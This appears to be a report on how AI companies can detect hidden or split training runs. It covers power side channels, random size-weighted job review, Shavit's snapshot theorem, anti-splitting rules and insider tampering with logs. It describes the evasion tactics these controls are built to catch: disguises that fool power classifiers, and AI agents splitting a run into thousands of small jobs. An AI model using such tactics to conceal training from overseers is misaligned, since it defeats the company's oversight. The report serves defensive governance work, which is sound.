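### A current probe on a single chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identified the type of work a chip was doing without using its software. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured changes in the current ten million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen.

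The weight update was the clearest sign of training. Moving data to and from memory probably limits the update's speed, so the chip briefly draws less power, in a pattern that inference doesn't produce.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time. The exception was a small kind of fine-tuning mixed with inference, which it caught between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power during the update raised this to at least 98%. They designed the rule after seeing which disguise the classifier missed most often, so it may work less well on a new disguise.

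The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so someone hiding the example run this way would need many more GPU-hours to finish it.

Putting a probe on every chip would be impractical in a cluster of 100,000, and the experiment covered only one chip of one type. A company could still fit probes to a few servers to check whether the software readings are accurate.

### Training in a whole site's power use

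In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether one power meter for a whole site could reveal training. They looked for the cycle in power draw that repeats about once a second during training. Its speed drifts as chips heat up or a slow machine delays the others, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it.

Their method borrows from techniques for tracking submarines and gravitational waves. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of 23 frequencies in each, between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for the path through the frames that gives the highest score:

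V = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₃₆ − J) / 36

L is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chosen frequency's strength and the median strength in that frame. J is a penalty of one for each step the path takes from one frequency to the next. Suppose a frequency is three times as strong as the median in each of 36 frames, so L is about 1.1, and it drifts by five steps in total. Then V = (39.6 − 5) / 36 = 0.96. Random fluctuations in inference can also be briefly strong, but a path has to jump between frequencies to connect them, which lowers its score.

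Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm so that 1% of five-minute periods without the main training run would trigger it, which put the threshold at about 0.91. At that setting, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, even when the cycle drifted a lot. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, so a company can't assume its existing meters are fast enough.

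All the power readings in these tests were simulated. Kimpson and colleagues used published measurements to model training, but they had to devise their own model of inference and couldn't check it against a real data centre. They used real hardware only to measure the overhead of hiding training, with a single chip and a very small language model.

The share of the site's power that the run uses also matters. In the main tests, the hidden run had 90% of the simulated AI load. The method still caught every run when that share fell to 20%, but the simulation gave the rest of the power to smaller training and fine-tuning runs, which have cycles of their own, so the result doesn't show that the method could find a run at 20% among ordinary inference. In another test, different classifiers caught every run when half of the load was unrelated work.

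The invented run uses 2% of the cluster's chips, a far smaller share than in any of these tests. A meter for the whole site would probably not detect it. A company would need meters on smaller groups of machines, so that the run made up most of what one meter measured.

Mislabelled training is harder to spot at a company that trains models all day, because permitted training produces the same kind of cycle. Some harmless work that isn't training does too. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads, including inference requests that arrived at regular intervals and a faulty-looking cycle in the power controls, and their classifiers labelled each one as training at least 97% of the time. Power metering is therefore most useful on machines that are supposed to only serve customers, where any sign of training would be worth a visit.

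### What hiding from the power meter costs

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings. Their detection method caught at least 95% of runs at 43 of those settings. The most effective disguise they found, a later variation, hid 73% of five-minute periods. It didn't slow the chips, but the model learned less from each token, so the small test model needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality.

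Most runs that go undetected for five minutes are caught within a day. The method combined evidence from many periods and, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, caught 44% of the best-disguised runs within an hour and 87% within a day. For nearly all of the other 13%, the evidence wasn't building up, so watching longer wouldn't have helped. A split run that went undetected on its first day might well go undetected on the other 20, because the same training cycle would continue from job to job.

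The extra computing that the disguise requires still helps the company, because other controls can detect it. The table applies the overheads from the two experiments to the example run, assuming they carry over to a run of this size.

| How the run is disguised | Effect on training | GPU-hours needed | Daily jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | None | 1,008,000 | 21 |
| Cheapest disguise against the probe | 28% slower | 1,400,000 | 30 |
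| Costliest disguise against the probe | 69% slower | 3,280,000 | 69 |
| Best disguise against the site meter | 93% more computing | 1,950,000 | 41 |

A hard budget covers every job, whatever its label, so someone who disguises a run needs 40% to 225% more unspent hours than they would for the same run undisguised.

### Whether a disguise can only add work

Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a training job can only increase the computing, speed and network capacity it needs, so a job above their thresholds will stay above them.

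A study by RAND, an American research organisation, found that cloud providers may miss training if they watch only operation counts. According to Ansari, it also suggested watching the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a total. Both training and inference consist largely of such operations, so this signal should help more with separating AI from other work, such as video rendering, than with finding training on a cluster full of language models.

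The two positions can be reconciled. Seferis and Fist are right that no label or decoy reduces the total number of operations. But a high total doesn't prove that a job is training, since a busy serving job also has a high total. They propose inspecting any job that might be training, which works if there are few large jobs and inspections require few resources. If a provider has thousands of large inference jobs and can't look inside them, it can't use operation counts to decide which one to inspect.

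Their claim is weaker for speed. Someone willing to wait can stay under a limit on operations per second by training more slowly, as happened with the disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment. Their limit would delay a leading model by years, but an insider may be training a smaller one.

Mixing inference into a training job can cause a classifier to mislabel it, because the job looks more like inference even though it includes just as much training. A company should therefore use total compute to decide which jobs to check, and use the classifier to set the order.

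### Reinforcement learning and small fine-tuning jobs

In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks are inference, and they can run as separate jobs on separate chips. A classifier that labels these jobs "inference" is correct, but the company's training total will be too low if it leaves out the compute they use.

If the example run were reinforcement learning and 80% of its computing went to generating attempts, only 9,600 GPU-hours a day would count as training. The run's counted total would pass 50,000 on the sixth day instead of the second, and would end at 201,600 instead of 1,008,000. The company can fix this by counting any job whose output goes into training. It can identify those jobs from a ledger like Dean and Larsen's, but not from a power meter.

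Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested reinforcement learning. The closest evidence is from the telemetry experiment's third round, which mixed training with a larger amount of inference. The retrained classifier caught 87% of those runs on average when its training data had no examples of that disguise. Reinforcement learning that nobody is trying to hide might be easier to recognise, but a company would have to test this on its own jobs.

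Small fine-tuning jobs were the hardest to detect in both experiments. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones, so the update is brief. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught only 42.6% of the recordings when the evader mixed LoRA with inference and knew how the classifier worked.

Timing makes small jobs even harder to recognise as training. Gargiulo and Kulp arranged for every training recording to contain at least one full update. A real job might go much longer between updates, so a monitor's random five-second sample could easily contain none.

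This weakness matters little for a hidden run of a million GPU-hours. A small fine-tuning job would be under the approval limit even with an accurate label, so the company needs other protection against it, such as controlling who can load the model's weights.

### What a company can read for itself

Researchers developed these methods for outsiders, but an employer can read the code, data and weights, which makes the job far easier.

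The most useful evidence is what a job saves. Training has to store new weights somewhere or the work is lost, while a job that serves a finished model has no reason to write a large file of weights. The company can give serving and evaluation jobs read-only access to models and block them from saving weights anywhere else. A mislabelled training job would then fail at its first checkpoint. This wouldn't require a classifier, but the company would also have to prevent jobs from sending the weights out over the network.

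The company can also compare the compute a serving job uses with its request log. One of the example's daily jobs does about 6.9 × 10^22 operations. A model with 100 billion weights, at 2 × 10^11 operations per token, could process around 346 billion tokens with that. Serving usually gets less useful arithmetic out of each chip, so the real figure would be lower, but a log with only a few million tokens would still need explaining. An insider could send the model fake requests, but answering them would take compute away from the hidden run.

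Reading the program is another option, and probably the quickest way to catch honest mistakes. The part that updates the weights is usually easy to find. A determined insider could make it harder to find, or have the job fetch different code after it starts, so the company should record the code that actually ran.

Classifiers are still useful because the people who check files and code can't look at everything, and someone may have tampered with the logs. A classifier that needs only 15 seconds of readings could also flag one of the example's jobs early, after it had used about eight GPU-hours. If a job is labelled "serving" but its readings look like training, the company can pause it and open its files before the first day's work is done.

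## Random review of small jobs and a ban on splitting

A company can also review some unflagged jobs. If every job below the limit has some chance of review, splitting a run into more jobs gives the company more chances to detect the split.

Suppose reviewers look at 5% of the jobs below the limit, chosen at random. The chance that they miss all 21 jobs in the example is 0.95^21, or 34%, so they have a 66% chance of picking at least one. If they look at 10% of jobs, that chance rises to 89%. It also rises if the insider splits the work more finely. With 41 smaller jobs, it is 88% even at the 5% rate.

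But a flat rate would waste most of the reviewers' time. The average job on Meta's clusters used about 38 GPU-hours. At that average, the example cluster would run about 63,000 jobs a day. Reviewing 5% of them would mean more than 3,000 reviews a day, nearly all of tiny experiments.

### Weighting reviews by GPU-hours

Reviewers can avoid this by picking a random chip at a random moment and looking at whatever job is running on it. Big jobs occupy more chips for longer, so they come up more often. If the chip is supposed to be idle, the reviewers can check that it is.

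Let λ be the average number of picks per GPU-hour. A job that uses g GPU-hours escapes with probability e^(−λg). If the picks are independent, a run split into jobs of g₁, g₂ and so on escapes completely with probability:

e^(−λg₁) × e^(−λg₂) × … = e^(−λ(g₁ + g₂ + …))

The sum in the exponent is the run's total compute, C, so:

chance of at least one pick = 1 − exp(−λC)

Changing the number, size or names of the pieces doesn't change the chance that at least one is picked for review. For that chance to be 95%, λC, the expected number of picks from the run, has to be about 3. In the example, that is one pick per 336,000 GPU-hours, or about seven a day on a fully used cluster. Each of the run's daily jobs then has a 13% chance of review, while a 38 GPU-hour experiment has about one chance in 8,800. Half the time, the first pick would come by the fifth day of the run.

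| Reviews per day | Chance of picking the example run | Chance of picking a run of 100,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 4% |
| 7 | 95% | 25% |
| 14 | 99.7% | 44% |
| 50 | Almost certain | 88% |

Random review is much weaker against runs only slightly over the limit, as the last column shows. A company worried about such runs also needs automatic aggregation.

Auditors of public spending have used size-weighted selection for years. The European Union has let the authorities that audit its spending programmes choose whether to give every item the same chance of selection or to give larger items a higher chance.

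Reviews should come at random times rather than as a quota of seven a day. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector with a fixed number of visits and an opponent who can count them. An insider who knew that the day's seven reviews were over could start a job without risking review that day. With independent picks, some days have three reviews and others have twelve, and many reviews in the morning don't make one less likely in the afternoon.

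The company can publish the average review rate as long as nobody can predict which jobs will be reviewed. *Audit Games* (2013) models a hospital checking whether employees misuse health records. In the model, the auditor commits to a strategy that the employee is assumed to know, and does better than if both sides chose their strategies at the same time.

The company should add reviews of flagged jobs without reducing the seven random reviews. *ReplayAudit* (2026) measured how much targeting suspicious steps can reduce the number of checks needed when a customer audits fine-tuning done by someone else. The experimenters trained a small language model for 100 steps, tampered with some of them, and calculated how many checks an auditor would need for at least a 90% chance of hitting a tampered step. For one kind of tampering at ten steps, ranking the steps by suspicion cut the number from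 20 to 6. But when the trainer had skipped five updates, none of them ranked as suspicious, and the number rose from 37 to 46. An insider would try to avoid suspicion, as in the second case.

### Shavit's theorem

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proved a similar result for chips instead of jobs. The paper proposes a way for governments to check that nobody is training a forbidden model. Each AI chip would save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days. Inspectors would later check a random sample of chips for snapshots from a forbidden run.

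A developer might hope to use many chips briefly, so that most of them never save a snapshot. Shavit showed that this can't lower the chance of detection. If a chip saves f snapshots a day on average and works on the run for t days, it holds at least one with probability 1 − e^(−ft). A run that needs K chip-days uses K/t chips, so the expected number of chips holding evidence is:

(K / t) × (1 − e^(−ft))

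This number grows as t shrinks. (The published proof has a slip in a derivative, but the theorem is correct.) The example run needs 42,000 chip-days:

| Chips used | Days on each | Chance that a chip holds a snapshot | Chips holding evidence | Inspections for a 90% chance, out of 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 21 | 88% | 1,755 | About 130 |
| 4,000 | 10.5 | 65% | 2,600 | About 87 |
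| 42,000 | 1 | 9.5% | 3,997 | About 56 |

The theorem holds whether the extra chips are used all at once or one group after another, so it applies to a run split into a sequence of jobs. Shavit also checked the opposite tactic, using fewer chips for longer. This lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even if the run takes 100 times as long, because inspectors visit more times during a longer run.

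The proof assumes that the total computing stays the same however the developer spreads it, and that inspectors sample after the run is over. Inspectors must choose from a complete list of chips, and the chips must save snapshots at moments the developer can't predict, because the developer could otherwise swap in fake weights just before a snapshot. Shavit admits that there is no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model, so some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee wouldn't cover them.

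An employer meets most of these conditions more easily than a government does, because it has a list of its chips and can read the jobs directly. The inspection workload is also similar. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat larger than the example, among 100,000 chips would take about 2,980 inspections a year, or eight a day. Catching a run 50 times larger would take only 60 a year. These were physical inspections, which cost far more than opening a job's files.

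*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives an exponential formula of the same form for customers who spot-check outsourced fine-tuning. Baker and colleagues warn that random sampling may fail to distinguish small violations from statistical noise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and that a developer might hide other work in this extra arithmetic. A company's reviewer should therefore check that the declared job is the only one running on those chips.

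### Whether the reviewer recognises the job

Random review only works if the reviewer can tell whether a job is part of a larger run. On its own, one piece of a split run looks like an ordinary job below the limit. The reviewer has to find out which checkpoint the job loaded and how much compute went into that checkpoint. The lineage record should show both.

A random review on the first day would find nothing wrong, because a 48,000 GPU-hour run is allowed. Shavit's calculation likewise excludes snapshots taken before a run passes the threshold. Excluding the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the example lowers the chance of detection from 95% to 94%.

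Let r be the chance that a reviewer recognises a piece of a split run. If each review is independent, the chance of catching the run is:

1 − exp(−rλC)

With r at 50%, seven reviews a day would catch the example run 78% of the time. But a cover story that fools a reviewer once will probably fool the same reviewer again. If reviewers always reach the same verdict on the same run, the chance of catching it falls to 50% × 95%, or about 48%. Doubling the number of reviews would raise it to just under 50%, and adding more could never raise it above 50%. Sending each selected job to a different reviewer should help, unless the reviewers all rely on the same misleading record.

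*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar case, in which an auditor inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls and recognises a faulty one 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. The paper concludes that better recognition and better targeting are worth more than extra auditors. In its formula, doubling the recognition rate has the same effect as doubling the number of inspections, so the choice between those two depends on what each costs. The case for better recognition is much stronger if auditors repeat their mistakes, missing the same fault in each audit.

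Running the whole job again is a poor way to check it. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest training runs from different random starting points end with different weights, so there is no single correct result for comparison. Shavit suggests rerunning only a short stretch from a saved checkpoint, with the recorded data and settings, to see whether the result comes close to the next recorded weights. For a company, the lineage lookup takes less work and answers the main question. If the job's owner can't produce the checkpoint, the reviewer should treat the review as failed and pause the job. Shavit says the same about developers who refuse an inspection and compares them with firms that refuse a financial audit.

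The company can estimate r, the chance that a reviewer recognises a piece of a split run, by planting tests. Someone outside the review team submits harmless jobs that look like such pieces, and the company counts how many the reviewers recognise. If they recognise 16 out of 20, the estimate is 80%, although with so few tests the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The tests also give reviewers a reason to stay alert. At seven reviews a day they will look at about 2,600 jobs a year, and in most years perhaps none will belong to a hidden run.

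### A rule against splitting

A written rule tells staff what the controls are for and gives the company grounds to act when it finds a split run. It could have two parts:

1. A training run needs approval before its jobs together use 50,000 GPU-hours.
2. Nobody may give false information about which run a job belongs to, or keep its checkpoints out of the lineage record.

The first part applies regardless of why someone used small jobs. The second bans concealment, which the company can usually prove from records that show, for example, a false project name or an unregistered copy of the weights. Neither part bans splitting itself, so a team can divide an approved run however it likes.

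The alternative is a purpose test, like the one in the US law against structuring cash transactions, which would forbid people to split work in order to avoid approval. Its main advantage is that it spares people who split work for honest reasons. It could also cover split jobs that the aggregation rule fails to group together. But someone has to establish the purpose, usually after the run is over, and nearly everyone can offer a plausible reason for small jobs. The purpose would be easier to prove against people who admit that they disliked the form, as many of the business owners in the IRS seizure cases did, than against a careful insider who admits nothing.

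Automatic aggregation can group jobs wrongly, but it is clearly better for deciding when to require a signature because it works before the job starts and needs no evidence of intent. Intent then matters only in disciplinary cases.

| Honest reason for small jobs | What the records show | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts after a failure | A chain of jobs that continue from saved checkpoints | The run's approval covers them, up to the approved total |
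| Parameter sweep (training many versions with different settings) | Many similar jobs using the same code and data | Each version has its own total unless the jobs share weights |
| Shared queue | A long run in pieces that fit between other people's jobs | One approval covers all the pieces |

Parameter sweeps are the easiest case to misjudge. A researcher who tries 200 settings at 500 GPU-hours each uses 100,000 GPU-hours, but no single model takes more than 500. Totaling jobs by user or by code would stop the sweep, while totaling them by model lineage would allow it. Allowing it is right under a rule meant to find powerful models, and the team's budget can limit the cost.

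Penalties should probably be mild for a missed signature and serious for false records. *Audit Games* includes a cost of punishment in its model, because heavy fines can create a bad working environment and lower productivity. A team that crosses the limit by accident should have its jobs paused until someone approves them. A harsher penalty would encourage the next team to hide its mistake.

Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies write internal usage policies, which would be a natural place for a ban on splitting jobs. Under their proposal, an internal team reports to an oversight board, which makes the final decisions and could consist of independent experts from outside the company. The team could also refer disputes about whether several jobs form one run to the board.

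### Jobs launched by AI agents

An AI agent can submit thousands of jobs as easily as one, so the effort of managing many jobs no longer discourages fine splitting. If an agent split the example run into 100,800 jobs of ten GPU-hours each, size-weighted review would still have a 95% chance of picking at least one. But the reviewer would find it harder to recognize that job as part of a larger run, because only its lineage would look unusual.

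Companies probably have much of the data they need to attribute these jobs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says leading AI companies probably track their computing meticulously to control costs and plan new infrastructure. It suggests that the harder part is sorting the computing into categories, one of which is the internal use of coding and research agents. That category covers the computing used to run the agent itself. If the agent launches a training job, the job's GPU-hours should count towards the model being trained.

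A ledger like Dean and Larsen's would trace agents' jobs back to a common source. Each job should carry a task number and the name of the person who assigned the task, so that the company can hold the next job once those from a single instruction total 50,000 GPU-hours. A named owner should take responsibility for any agent that works continuously without new instructions. No agent should be able to approve a job that it or another agent submitted under the same task.

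A purpose test works especially badly for agents. An agent told to finish quickly might choose one-day jobs because they start sooner, without anyone intending to avoid the rule. The first part of the rule still applies, because it depends only on the total.

### People who control the controls

Some staff could get around both random review and the ban without clever splitting. An administrator might delete job records or repeat the random draw until it misses a particular job. An executive might raise the limit or exempt a project. Baker and colleagues observe that someone avoiding detection will target the part of a system least likely to catch them, so the system is roughly as good as its weakest part. More reviews won't stop an administrator who can edit the list that reviewers draw from.

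A second copy of the logs guards against tampering if the people who could alter the original can't change the copy. The scheduler can send each entry, as it is created, to storage that another team runs, and the review team can make its random draw from that copy. Shavit proposed a stricter design, in which each chip would compute a hash (a short code that changes if the underlying data changes) of every weight snapshot and send it to a server the inspectors trust. The chip couldn't resume work until the server acknowledged receipt. If an administrator later altered the saved weights, they would no longer match the hash. The process would lose some time because other chips in the same job may have to wait. Shavit presented this as a design with unsolved problems, so it isn't evidence that the method works in practice.

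Changes to the limit should require approval from two people. OpenAI already requires this for changes to the code that configures its research infrastructure, which suggests it is workable. But a second person might not refuse a request from their own boss, so at least one approver should work outside the chain of command of the executive requesting the change. Exceptions should expire after a set time, and exempt projects should remain subject to random review. Forethought recommends that AI companies build information security strong enough to hold against their own senior executives. A rule that the chief executive can suspend alone doesn't meet that standard.

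Outside auditors depend on the company for access, though not on the executive for promotion. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert their own training or oversight. They have the right to explain publicly what limits they worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of checking the company's alignment tests. Both projects study how models behave, and neither description includes an audit of who uses the chips.

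Critics think the access is too narrow. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's assessors, OpenAI has to be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Having to involve the company first would seriously deter someone who wanted to report a hidden run.

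An auditor with much less access could still do useful work on compute. An auditor who independently drew one job a day at random from the second copy of the logs would have a 34% chance of picking a piece of the example run. That chance is low, but no executive could quietly cancel the draw.

The remaining safeguard is an employee who notices something and reports it. California's SB 53 offers such employees some protection, which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* analyses. Any employee can report a violation of the law to the authorities. Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic risk even when nobody has broken a law. The risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and update the board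 on the reports every quarter.

Breaking an internal approval limit isn't illegal in itself, so an engineer who reported the example run might not qualify for legal protection. But SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and it protects employees who report a failure to do so. A company could therefore extend this protection to reports of hidden runs by adding its approval rule to its framework, though an executive who planned to avoid the rule would have a reason to leave it out.

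The protection also doesn't cover contractors or outside organisations that evaluate models. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. LawAI thinks such a small fine won't deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, although an employee who sues can also win damages. Whistleblowers can only report a run they know about, and Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowing and similar measures would reliably expose a small secret use of a leading model, because so few people need to be involved. A single administrator with a few AI agents might be able to carry out the example run without any colleague knowing enough to report it.
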